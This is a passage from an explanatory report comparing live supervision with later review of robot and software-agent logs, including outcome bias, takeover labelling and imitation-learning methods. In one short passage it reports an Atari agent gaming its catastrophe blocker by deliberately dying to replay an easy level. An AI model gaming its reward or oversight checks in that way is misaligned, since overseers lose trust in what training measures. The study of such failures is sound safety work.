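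To hide the outcome from reviewers, the delivery company would have to cut the video before the moment of contact and also withhold the complaint, the contact alarm and the repair record. Reviewers can also guess the outcome from how the clips were selected. If they know that most of their clips come from the contact sensor, they will assume that each one ends in contact, so the company should mix in near misses and ordinary encounters.

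Cutting the recording at the decision goes further, because the reviewer sees only what came before it. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this format to test judgment about scientific research. It contains 248 cases, drawn from 26 projects, in which a senior researcher had corrected an AI agent's plan. In one case, a small language model had scored zero on a set of coding tasks, and the agent planned to try a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small one, and an audit later found that the scoring program had failed to extract the model's answers. The people and models taking the test saw the project's record from before the correction, along with both plans, and chose which to pursue.

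Researchers new to the projects chose the corrected plan 73.4% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the best model that could see the record. People can apparently judge many decisions without seeing what followed, though they disagreed with the answer key on about a quarter of these cases. The cases are not typical, because Sun and colleagues kept those on which models gave varying answers.

The answer key depended partly on what happened later, because a language model wrote the cases after reading each project's complete history and used the later investigation to help reconstruct the corrected plan. Sun and colleagues reviewed the cases to separate what was known at the time from what came out afterwards. Still, if a plan became the right answer partly because it worked, some of the "wrong" choices may have been reasonable bets. A delivery company that tests reviewers on clips with known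 answers could have the same problem. If it picked the dangerous clips from the contact records, it would reward reviewers for guessing the outcome.

### Rating the decision and the ending separately

An easier option is to leave the ending in and ask reviewers two questions, one about the robot's decision and one about what happened. The experiments give little reason to think this is enough, because Baron and Hershey told participants to rate the quality of the thinking and the endings still influenced their ratings.

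One reason may be that an ending draws attention to particular arguments. In a second experiment, people rated the importance of reasons for and against each decision. When doctors decided to operate, a good ending made the reasons in favour seem more important relative to those against. Someone who has just watched a patient die finds the 8% risk hard to disregard, even if she tries to judge as though she didn't know the outcome. The experiment found no such shift for decisions that patients made or decisions about diagnostic tests, so attention can explain only part of the bias.

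When the reviewer gives her rating may therefore matter more than how the question is worded. She could watch the clip up to the decision and submit a rating that she can't change, then watch the rest and record what happened. The company would get a judgment unaffected by the outcome for its cost function, and a record of the outcome for its counts. This takes slightly longer than one viewing with one question, mostly because of the interruption.

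Prompts can also reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others in which the bias shrank when people first had to consider the decision maker's intentions. For near misses, BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA's safety climate, which found that recognition of near misses rose when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. The account comes from one researcher's university, and organisations whose leaders stress safety may differ in other ways. Still, if a delivery company praises its reviewers for the number of clips they clear, they probably won't spend long on a pass that hurt nobody.

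### Simulating other endings

An episode has only one ending, but a simulator can produce many from the same starting point. Engineers can recreate a close pass and run it 1,000 times with small changes in how the pedestrian walks. If about 50 runs end in contact, they can label the pass with an estimated risk of 5%, rather than relying on a reviewer's opinion or the actual ending.

When a safety driver takes control of a car, the ending no longer shows what the automated system would have done, so Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver hadn't stepped in. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix and lists 47 collisions and minor contacts. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 occurred only in simulation, so a record based on real endings would have left out more than 60% of the total. The simulated results depend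 on Waymo's assumptions about how the car and other road users would have behaved. If the simulated pedestrians jumped aside too quickly, for example, dangerous passes would look safe.

Software agents are easier to simulate because much of their environment consists of tools that a program can imitate. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that answer e-commerce questions, replays a recorded run up to a chosen step and then lets an agent continue. It returns the same recorded tool responses each time and disables steps that would write to real systems.

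At the chosen step, the agent received a correct value, an obvious failure or a wrong value that looked plausible. A plausible wrong value might be a tool's report that a user is interested in "blockchain" when the user mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The researchers built 167 sets of these three versions and tested ten language models. A plausible wrong value roughly halved the success rate compared with a correct one.

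*RITE* measures how agents cope, and no people reviewed the runs. But it suggests a way to expose luck in a log. Suppose an agent never checks what its tools tell it, and the tools happened to be right. A reviewer would see a successful run and probably pass it. Continuing the same run from a wrong value would show what that habit can lead to. (Shen and colleagues' restarts, by contrast, left the recorded history unchanged.)

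### What later steps can show

Cutting the recording at the decision can mislead reviewers, because later steps sometimes explain what an action was for. Suppose a delivery robot suddenly stops on an empty pavement. The robot looks faulty if the clip ends there, but two seconds later a child on a scooter comes out of a gateway. The robot had detected her through a gap in the hedge.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, measured the effect of this kind of hindsight on AI judges. In the text-based household game they used, an agent might have to heat a mug and then put it on a table, but agents standing at the table often put it down cold. The researchers collected situations like this in which the agent went on to succeed, and asked six models whether its next action had helped. One model, JEV, gave these actions an average score of 0.41 out of 1 when given the run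 only up to that point, and 0.59 when given the whole run. The other five models also gave higher scores when given the whole run.

On its own, that increase could be outcome bias. All of these runs succeeded, and although the researchers had removed the outcome labels, a judge that sees the hot mug on the table at the end may score all the earlier actions higher. Comparing actions within the same run is more convincing, because they all share one ending. When asked whether each action had helped, JEV scored actions that completed part of the task 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. The difference was only 0.05 when it was asked whether the task would succeed after each action, because it had seen the whole run and its scores mostly reflected the ending.

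The wording of the question also affected training. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to play the game, using JEV's scores alongside a reward for finishing the task. With only the reward for finishing, the model succeeded on 72.8% of tasks. Success rose to 82.9% when they added scores for whether each action had helped, but fell to 69.3% when they instead added scores for whether the task would succeed. In a shopping game, both sets of scores improved on the reward for finishing alone, and the scores for whether each action had helped again led to more success, at 71.4% against 68.3%.

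Human reviewers may not respond to the wording as these models did, but the two-stage procedure could let them use hindsight. After submitting her first rating, the delivery reviewer would watch the rest of the clip and could add a second rating, with a reason. Engineers would use the second rating if the reason is something the robot had detected at the time, such as the child behind the hedge, and keep the first if the reason is only that nobody got hurt.

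They would also have to ask safety reviewers whether the action put anyone at risk, instead of whether it helped. A close pass often does help a robot finish its delivery, so a judge could truthfully say it helped. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether seeing the rest of the run makes judgments of risk more accurate.

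## What is lost when nobody can step in?

Even with a complete recording and no outcome bias, a reviewer learns that a delivery robot touched a pedestrian only after it has happened. A live supervisor could have stopped the robot, which a retrospective label can't do. By steering it herself, she would also have shown it what to do instead and added a manoeuvre to the log that the robot might never have tried, and a label alone provides neither.

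### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested how much harm a live supervisor can prevent while an agent learns. They defined one kind of event as a catastrophe in each of three Atari games. The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Agents that trained without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

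For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. A classifier called the Blocker learned from these decisions and then took over from the person, with the game running at normal speed. The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001.

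In a comparison closer to retrospective review, the agent received the penalty but nothing blocked its actions. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but never stopped entirely. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. After the agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it kept learning from other experience, and the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action sometimes rose back to 0.3. When they switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action, the attempts stopped. A delivery company that freezes each policy before release would avoid forgetting during deliveries, but the robots could still forget during retraining if the training data no longer includes old clips of close passes.

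The experiment included only harms that someone can avert at the last moment, for example by stopping a delivery robot. A supervisor who sees a software agent announce the wrong result may be 40 steps too late to intervene.

The supervisors' own labels also contained mistakes. An early Blocker for Road Runner worked until the agent found that it could score more by moving to the top right corner and waiting to be killed, which let it repeat the easy first level. The researchers reviewed the 20,000 frames labelled during hours of live supervision, spent 20 minutes correcting errors and retrained the Blocker. After this retrospective review and retraining, the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

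### The labour of watching for catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time that their method needs as

$$C = t_{human} \times \rho \times N_{cat}$$

Here $t_{human}$ is the time a person takes per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{cat}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, for a total of a little over four hours. The total was this low because the new agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay away, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the expected time was at least a year.

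The safer the agent, the longer a person has to watch to see each example of danger. In the delivery fleet, a close pass occurs once in 100 minutes of driving, so a supervisor would need 200 hours to see 120 examples while watching one robot, or 33 hours while watching six, if she noticed every one. With triage, reviewers would find 120 in about 25 hours. Review is at least as good as live supervision for collecting examples, but it leaves the pedestrians unprotected in the meantime.

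### Two weeks of close passes

Suppose the delivery fleet runs 1,000 episodes a day, and the company needs 14 days to review the log and retrain and release the policy. At the usual rates, the robots make 20 close passes and touch one person each day, which adds up to 280 close passes and about 14 contacts before the new policy goes out. A live supervisor who stopped 70% of the close passes would have prevented about 10 of those contacts. Retrospective review, however good, could prevent them only by being faster.

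Preventing these contacts would take a lot of labor. The fleet drives for 467 hours in those two weeks, so with one supervisor per robot, each prevented contact would take about 48 hours of work. With one supervisor for every six robots, it would take about 8 hours if she still stopped 70% of the close passes. That seems optimistic, since many would be over before she could react.

Live supervisors also step in when they don't need to. If the same supervisor stopped the robot in 5% of the other 13,720 episodes, she would make 686 needless stops alongside 196 useful ones. Corrections can also make things worse. This happened in almost a third of the takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues studied, though they measured task progress, not safety.

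Some engineers are therefore trying to automate intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a project on robots that learn in the real world, trains a separate agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to return control. A person can still take over if needed.

The company can also act before it has a new policy. If the first day's clips showed that most close passes happened on narrow pavements, it could make every robot wait there from the next morning. If that rule halved the close passes for the remaining 13 days, it would prevent six or seven contacts. But it would make many parcels late, and it would help only with a danger the reviewers had already recognised.

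### Knowing what the robot should have done

An "unsafe" label marks the robot's action as wrong but doesn't identify a better one. If the robot can only go or wait, the better action is obvious. But a real robot sets its speed and steering many times a second, and ruling out one combination leaves many others. Reinforcement learning can search among them by trial and error, which on a real pavement means more close passes. Behaviour cloning only copies what is in the log, so if engineers drop the unsafe segments, it may have hardly any examples of a robot that is too close to somebody and has to get away.

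Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why such examples matter. Suppose a policy copies an expert and chooses wrongly in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert reaches. A wrong choice can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has nothing to copy and may choose wrongly at every remaining step. This is compounding error. Over $T$ steps there are $T$ chances to make the first mistake, and each can spoil up to $T$ steps, so the guarantee is only

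$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, with a cost of at most 1 per step. For a two-minute delivery with one decision a second and one wrong choice in 1,000, the extra cost could reach 14.4. If mistakes didn't compound, it would be 0.12. The larger figure is a worst case, but problems exist in which the cost does grow with the square of $T$.

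Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it visits. DAgger adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats the process. The extra cost is roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards, and $\varepsilon$ now refers to errors in the situations that the learners visited. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost no longer grows with the square of $T$. If a single mistake can ruin the episode, the method may not help.

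In a racing game on a track that floats in space, a policy trained to copy a human driver kept falling off, no matter how many laps the driver demonstrated. The laps were nearly identical, so they showed little about how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training and never fell off after 15.

### Giving the right action afterwards

The expert can label actions for DAgger from a recording because she doesn't need to control the agent. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, did this with a small drone that learned to fly through a forest. At first the pilot moved a joystick while the drone flew itself, and the software recorded his commands without carrying them out. His commands came late because he didn't expect the drone's turns. The team then let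 him label the video after the flight, played at a third of normal speed.

The pilot also tended to turn too hard because he couldn't see how the drone would respond. His labels improved when a line on the screen showed roughly where his command would take the drone. In an indoor test with artificial trees, the pilot no longer had to intervene after three rounds of training.

Labelling afterwards supplied the correct actions, but the pilot still had to be present during the flights to protect the drone. DAgger needs examples from wherever the learner goes, even when it is heading for a tree, and the team let the pilot take over or force a landing to avoid a crash.

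People may also be worse at naming the right action than at performing it. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), 10 students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. Each student then trained one policy by giving 40 more demonstrations, and another by watching 40 of the robot's own attempts at half speed and marking what it should have done. The policies given extra demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those given retrospective labels.

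Five of the students then tried to reproduce their own controller movements in the labelling interface. Their labels correlated with the original movements at 0.60 for rotation but only 0.22 for forward and backward movement. This supports Kelly and colleagues' expectation that people choose better actions when they can feel the effect of their control. But the robot's attempts also included awkward positions that were harder to learn from, so poor labels may explain only part of the gap. The comparison was with full demonstrations, not live takeovers.

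In simulated grid worlds with a perfect expert, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger clearly beat training on demonstrations when the policy was a simple linear model. With a more flexible model and enough data, the two did about equally well. The racing game and the drone both used linear models, so their results may overstate DAgger's benefit for a modern neural network. Such a network still needs examples of recovery, and live takeovers are one source.

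### Actions that the log doesn't contain

A log records only what the old policy did. Suppose no delivery robot has ever tried to avoid a pedestrian by reversing into a driveway. Relabelling the log can't show whether that would work. This is a problem of coverage, meaning how well the log includes the situations a new policy would reach and the actions it would take. A reward model may also score such an unfamiliar action far too highly, as did the early models that Cabi and colleagues had to correct.

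The usual remedy is pessimism, which means judging an action by the low end of what it might plausibly be worth. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to logs with preference comparisons. Their algorithm keeps every reward model that explains the reviewers' choices nearly as well as the best one, then chooses the policy

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \left( J(\pi; r) - \bar{r}_{ref} \right)$$

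Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of remaining reward models, and $J(\pi; r)$ is the average total reward policy $\pi$ would earn if model $r$ were right. $\bar{r}_{ref}$ is the average reward $r$ assigns to a reference set of episodes, usually taken from the log. The formula subtracts it because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

Suppose two models explain the comparisons equally well. Relative to the reference episodes, both score waiting at −1, but one scores reversing at 1 and the other at −8. The worst-case scores are −1 for waiting and −8 for reversing, so the robot waits. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the chosen policy is nearly as good as any policy that the log covers well. The guarantee doesn't extend to policies outside that coverage, so if reversing were the best manoeuvre, the company might never find out.

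Pessimism can also favour a known danger over an unfamiliar alternative. In a town where robots have always squeezed past people and never waited, the log might show that squeezing past is worth about −5, while waiting is worth −8 under one plausible model. A pessimistic robot would then keep squeezing past. A single supervisor could add the missing action to the log by spending a few days making the robots wait for people.

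### Asking experts what would have happened

Reviewers can sometimes fill such a gap with a counterfactual annotation, an estimate of what another action would have led to. Tang and Wiens (*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, 2023) propose this for medicine, where a clinician might estimate how a patient would have done on a different treatment. They use the annotations to estimate how well a new policy would perform before anyone tries it.

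Tang and Wiens show that adding each annotation to the log as if it were another episode can give a wrong estimate, even when every annotation is correct. Suppose that half of the delivery fleet's pavements are empty and half are crowded. A robot scores 1 on an empty pavement and 0 on a crowded one, whichever side it drives on, so every policy is worth 0.5. The log contains one episode of each kind, both with the robot on the left. A reviewer correctly notes that the robot would also have scored 1 on the right side of the empty pavement. If her note is added as a third episode, two thirds of the log shows empty pavements, and the estimate for a new policy rises from 0.5 to 2/3.

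They divide the weight of the original episode between what happened and what the reviewer thinks would have happened. The empty pavement then counts once in total, and the estimate returns to 0.5. Without this correction, dangerous encounters would probably seem more common than they are, because reviewers would annotate close passes far more often than uneventful trips.

Reweighting doesn't correct an annotation that is wrong, however. In *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, the researchers expect expert annotations to be biased and inconsistent. They recommend using them only to train a model of the reward, then correcting that model with real outcomes:

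$$\hat{R}(s, \pi_e) + \frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\left(r - \hat{R}(s, a)\right)$$

The first term is the reward the model predicts for the new policy $\pi_e$ in situation $s$. The second term compares the real reward $r$ for the logged action $a$ with the model's prediction, and gives more weight to actions that the new policy takes more often than the old policy $\pi_b$ did.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average even if the annotations are biased, but only if the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one would take. If the annotations make squeezing past look harmless, the recorded contacts will correct the model. But the log has no outcomes for reversing into driveways, so it can't correct a mistaken annotation there, where the company most needed the expert's help. The proof and the simulated tests also cover only single decisions,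 whereas over a whole delivery a reviewer would have to imagine everything that followed.

### When the losses are small

Little of this matters in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt during the 14 days and engineers can try reversing into a driveway 1,000 times. But Saunders and colleagues warn that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that tasks involving people are the most safety-critical.

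The losses are also small when somebody can undo the action. If a software agent puts a document in the wrong folder, a reviewer can move it back the next day, but she can't recall a confidential file that the agent has emailed to a customer. Saunders and colleagues suggest blocking an action that may lead to an unfamiliar situation until a person has judged it. That is practical for an email, which can wait an hour for approval, but not for a robot that has to react immediately to a pedestrian in front of it.

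When an action can't be undone, the damage from delayed review depends on how often harm occurs and how severe it is. If the delivery robots scuffed one doorframe a month, a two-week wait would allow about half a scuff on average, and paying someone to watch 467 hours of driving would make no sense. The case for waiting is much weaker for a fleet of cars. If contacts were 100 times rarer than in the delivery fleet, a supervisor who stopped 70% of them would prevent only one for every 4,800 hours of watching, but that contact might have killed someone.

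## How are live takeovers and later review combined?

In several recent robot projects, an operator stays ready to take over, and engineers train the next policy on both the takeovers and the rest of the recording. The reviewers' work ranges from making one mark per failed run to making hundreds of thousands of marks on video. Another project uses later versions of the policy instead of reviewers to correct the old runs.

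### Takeovers as labels

When an operator takes over, the log records a moment when the operator thought the robot was going wrong. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) uses these records to teach a model to spot mistakes at a sandwich station, where two robot arms place six ingredients in order. The station already logged when a person was in control, so the training labels needed no extra annotation.

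But a takeover doesn't start and end when the mistake does. The operator takes over some time after the action that caused the problem, then stays in control while repairing the situation. Labelling the whole takeover as a mistake would penalise the repair. Sa and colleagues therefore start the "mistake" label 1.5 seconds before the takeover and end it 3 seconds after the takeover begins. They leave the 3.5 seconds before the label out of this part of the training, because the mistake may or may not have started by then. If a supervisor took over a delivery robot at second 41, the program would label seconds 39.5 to 44 as a mistake and ignore seconds 36 to 39.5.

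A fixed shift works well for mistakes that show quickly, but it would miss the cause of most of the computer-use failures described earlier, because they surfaced many steps after the original mistake.

Reviewers still do some of the labelling. For a failed run, a person marks the stage at which it went wrong, and a formula turns that mark into a value for every frame. In a successful run, the value of frame $k$ out of $N$ is

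$$v_k = 0.99^{\,N-1-k}$$

which rises to 1 at the end. A failed run follows the same curve up to the failing stage and then decays by 1% per frame. A run that fails at the second ingredient peaks at about 0.33, and one that fails at the fifth peaks at about 0.64. The simpler choice of giving every frame of a failed run a value of 0 would teach the model that good early work predicts failure. Sa and colleagues also asked a language model to find the failing stage, but its average error was 21% of the episode, which is longer than one of the six stages.

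Because takeover labels are noisier than manual ones, the researchers take only 20% of the training frames from them and validate the model on manual labels. Adding the takeover labels raised average precision (where 1 is perfect) from 0.38 to 0.82 on 24 held-out episodes. The share of mistakes that the model flagged before the operator took over rose from 35% to 95%, with 5% of healthy frames wrongly flagged in both cases. But this test used takeovers as the correct answers, so it shows that the model learned when operators step in but doesn't show whether they were right to.

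That distinction would matter for the delivery fleet, where the hypothetical supervisor stopped 196 close passes in two weeks but also made 686 needless stops, so 78% of her takeovers would produce false labels. Reviewers could watch a ten-second clip of each takeover in about two and a half hours at normal speed. They would still need to find the 84 close passes she missed, because without a takeover these look like good driving in the log.

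Sa and colleagues also used their model to decide how much each frame should count when they retrained the robot's policy. The robot completed 17 of 20 sandwiches with each of two weighting schemes, and 14 of 20 with a policy that gave extra weight only to takeovers. They say this difference is within noise. The takeover-weighted policy failed four times by picking up an ingredient it had already placed. The other two retrained policies never did this, but neither did the policy used before retraining.

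Takeovers can also label software agents' mistakes, although *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested this with a fixed rule in place of a human supervisor.

### Outcome labels plus corrections

RECAP makes use of whole runs, including the failures. The robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced it in November 2025 to train π*0.6, a vision-language-action model, which is a policy that takes in camera images and a written instruction. Sa and colleagues describe the method briefly, and *ROVE* (2026), a project on humanoid robots, gives a fuller account of its own version of it. The steps are roughly these:

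1. The policy runs, and operators sometimes take over. The log keeps demonstrations, unassisted runs and takeovers.
2. Each run receives a success or failure label, and a program converts the labels into rewards. In *ROVE*'s version, nearly every step costs 1 and a failure costs 500.
3. A model called a critic learns to predict the total reward still to come. If success is likely, this is roughly minus the number of steps left.
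4. The program calculates the advantage of each short block of actions, meaning how much better things went than the critic expected:

$$A = \sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1} r_i + V(s_{t+H}) - V(s_t)$$

5. The program tags a block as good if its advantage is above a threshold. It tags human corrections as good without checking their advantage.
6. The policy learns to copy all the blocks, good and bad, with the tag as an extra input. When the robot runs, engineers ask for good actions. The new runs then go into the next round.

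Here $H$ is the length of a block, $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction in situation $s$. Suppose the critic predicts 60 more steps before a 16-step block and 40 after it. The advantage is −16 − 40 + 60 = 4, because the robot is now four steps ahead of the critic's initial prediction.

A reviewer needs to give only one label per run. A lucky ending also affects the tag less than it affects a return-conditioned policy, because the critic predicts what usually follows the block. But these rewards measure only speed and success, so a delivery robot that saves four steps by squeezing past someone would get a "good" tag unless the engineers also penalized the close pass.

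### When the correction is poor

*ROVE* argues against tagging every human correction as good. Its operators control a humanoid with jointed hands by moving their own bodies, and they must match the robot's pose before they can take over. Even skilled operators often hesitate at first or pull the hands back. *ROVE* calls this period adaptation and separates it from the recovery that follows. It places the failure penalty at the end of adaptation, so the critic learns to give low values to what came before that point. The critic then scores the corrections like any other actions.

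On both tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, a policy that copied all the corrections did worse than one that learned from demonstrations alone. With *ROVE*'s method, success rose over repeated rounds from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% on the toaster. The method also did better on average than *ROVE*'s version of RECAP, but the two methods train their critics differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring the corrections.

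A more direct test moved the penalty from the end of adaptation to the start of the takeover and kept the other settings the same. Success on the whiteboard fell from 13 of 20 trials (65%) to 10 of 20 (50%). The objection is plausible and fits Teegavarapu and colleagues' findings on takeovers, but this test is too small to establish it.

*ROVE*'s critic has a feature that would be risky in safety work. It leans towards the better outcomes in the log, because an average over many clumsy attempts would understate what the robot could achieve. During training, an error counts with weight $\tau$ if the outcome was better than predicted and $1-\tau$ if it was worse. Take the earlier example in which a close pass scores 0 with 95% probability and −100 otherwise, and suppose that $\tau$ is 0.9. The critic's value $v$ for the close pass then satisfies

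$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times (0 - v) = 0.1 \times 0.05 \times (v + 100)$$

so $v$ is about −0.6. The true average is −5, and waiting scores −1, so the critic would now prefer the close pass. Optimism makes sense when better outcomes come from better wiping, but not when they come from luck.

### Asking operators to demonstrate recovery

Giving operators a procedure can also improve corrections. In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the operator takes over when failure seems imminent, moves the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the current subtask. The episode ends there, because anything later would start from a situation the operator had helped to create.

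Hu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot on about five hours of data, including the initial demonstrations, and it hung a shirt on a hanger in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier project had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The robots and set-ups differed, but Hu and colleagues also found that robots learned more with their method than with ordinary corrections from the same amount of data.

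Reviewers could not easily have found these recoveries in an existing log. In a sample from DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings, only 3.68% of episodes contained one. People could stage mistakes and recover from them, but Hu and colleagues expect staged mistakes to differ from those the policy makes. DAgger collects its labels in the states the learner reaches for the same reason.

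Moving backwards also looks like failure on a simple progress curve, so a reviewer or model that marks every loss of progress as bad would discard the first half of each correction. The critic therefore has to allow for backward moves that can help.

The benefit comes from being able to try again. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, all three attempts fail only 12.5% of the time. Retrying works for hanging a shirt, because a failed attempt usually leaves the shirt and hanger intact, but a delivery robot that has knocked somebody over can't undo the harm by trying again.

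### Cutting whole runs into segments

*HELP*, the project with two operators and twelve robots, uses much more review, though most of it happens before the robots start. Two people do the live work. A floor operator watches the robots, decides when one needs help and resets the scenes, often choosing arrangements in which the policy tends to fail. A teleoperator, whose training can take months, controls the robots remotely through a virtual-reality headset. A model trained on the floor operator's past decisions can also request a takeover.

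Separately, annotators had reviewed recordings from public datasets and from the laboratory's own robot. They marked moments when the state of the task changed and gave each a progress value from −100 to 100, with negative values meaning the robot had left things worse than at the start. They also described what had gone wrong and how to correct it. The laboratory's recordings include failures people caused on purpose, because public datasets contain mostly successful runs. After curation, the collection had 28,167 videos and about 375,000 marks.

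Zhai and colleagues trained a model, VLAC-CUT, on most of these marks to do the reviewing during deployment. It cuts each unassisted run into segments, keeps those that make progress or recover from a mistake, and drops those that idle or lead to failure. The engineers then train the policy on the kept segments, the takeovers, and the original demonstrations.

To measure what the segments added, Zhai and colleagues trained pairs of policies from the same starting point with the same number of takeovers. In the second round of a task with a laboratory plate reader, throughput rose from 18 to 25 successful runs an hour with takeovers alone and to 42 with takeovers plus segments, a gain 3.43 times as large. In the first round of a test-tube task, throughput rose from 14 to 19 with takeovers alone and to 20 with takeovers plus segments, a gain 1.20 times as large. The ratios for the other five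 comparisons fell between these two.

The policies trained with segments had more data as well as better-chosen data, and Zhai and colleagues did not train a policy on the same runs uncut. The experiment therefore shows that unassisted runs are worth using after VLAC-CUT edits them, but not how much of the gain comes from the editing. The matched budgets also exclude the annotators' time. That may be fair if the model can be reused for many later tasks, but a company starting from scratch would have to pay for that time.

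Some evidence suggests that editing helps. On a refrigerator task, success rose from 20% to 45% after the first round, but successful runs slowed from 72 to 85 seconds because the robot had learned to make mistakes and recover. After the second round, success reached 80% and the average time fell to 67 seconds. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to better unassisted runs, from which the robot learned to act correctly on the first attempt.

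VLAC-CUT is still far from reliable as a reviewer. On held-out videos, its average precision was 96% for forward steps but only 39% for backward steps, which are much rarer. The best competing model scored 22% on backward steps. A delivery company could use the method, but its annotators would have to mark danger as well as progress.

### Letting later policies do the relabelling

Every design so far depends on people's judgments of what the robot did. In *Old Experience, New Lessons*, Li and colleagues instead replace the reviewer with later policies. People still take over live, but nobody reviews the unassisted parts of the log afterwards.

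The SeRA method gives later versions of the policy the situations recorded in old runs and collects the action each would take. If at least ten versions are available and they nearly agree, the newest version's action becomes the new label. Training then favours any action no further from the new label than the old action was, so the policy doesn't have to copy exactly a label that may be slightly wrong.

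In a tomato-picking task, SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 8 of 20 for a method that learned only from complete blocks of human actions. Both had the same human feedback and training time. Without relabelling, SeRA succeeded in 12 trials, four more than the other method, because it also used blocks in which a person had controlled only some of the steps. Relabelling therefore accounts for the other four additional successes.

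The safeguards had a large effect in a simulated assembly task. The success rate was 98.9% with the full method, 36.3% when the policy had to copy the new labels almost exactly, and 9.5% when the program accepted labels without checking for agreement.

Li and colleagues also found that copying the robot's own old actions usually lowered success in simulation, even when the program kept only successful runs. *HELP* also copies old actions, apparently with good results. The difference might be that its model drops the bad parts of a run, which a filter based on success keeps. No experiment has compared the two methods directly.

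SeRA's one clear advantage over a human reviewer is that it supplies an action for every relabelled step with little human effort. But the later policies reflect only what people have taught them. If no supervisor ever stopped a delivery robot from squeezing past people at bus stops, the later versions might all do the same, and SeRA would label that action as correct. A human reviewer could recognise the danger without having seen a correction. Li and colleagues suggest using disagreement between versions to decide where to ask people for more help, but that would also miss the problem at bus stops, because the versions would all choose the same action there.

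### Which kind of supervision suits which danger?

These projects measured task success and speed. None compared live supervision with later review for harms that differ in severity or in how easy they are to undo, so advice on those points rests mainly on reasoning. The conditions can also conflict. A severe but rare harm calls for somebody who can stop it, but that person will spend nearly all of her time watching nothing happen. Automatic alerts such as Sa and colleagues' could reduce the watching, provided the company checks how many dangers the alerts miss.

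| Condition | Suitable supervision | What this rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Harm would be severe | Both: live supervision to prevent it, review to find what the supervisor missed | Mostly reasoning. Experiments with Atari games show that a person can block harm during training |
| Harm is mild and somebody can undo it | Later review | Reasoning |
| Nobody can undo the harm | Live supervision, or approval in advance if the action can wait | Reasoning |
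| Danger is rare | Later review with triage and random audits, plus live supervision if the harm would be severe | Partly evidence. Laboratory studies show that attention declines and that people detect fewer signals when these are rare, but the savings in hours are arithmetic |
| The log shows the danger clearly | Later review | Reasoning |
| The log leaves the danger out | Live supervision by somebody on site, since a remote supervisor may see only the same video | Partly evidence. Proofs and simulations show how partial recordings mislead training, but nobody tested the remedy |
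| The policy needs an example of the right action | Both: live takeovers, then review to remove poor corrections | Evidence for takeovers from Hu and colleagues. Weaker evidence for sorting them from *ROVE* |
| The log already contains good actions mixed with bad ones | Later review, or a model trained on reviewers' marks | Evidence from Zhai and colleagues, for task performance but not for safety |
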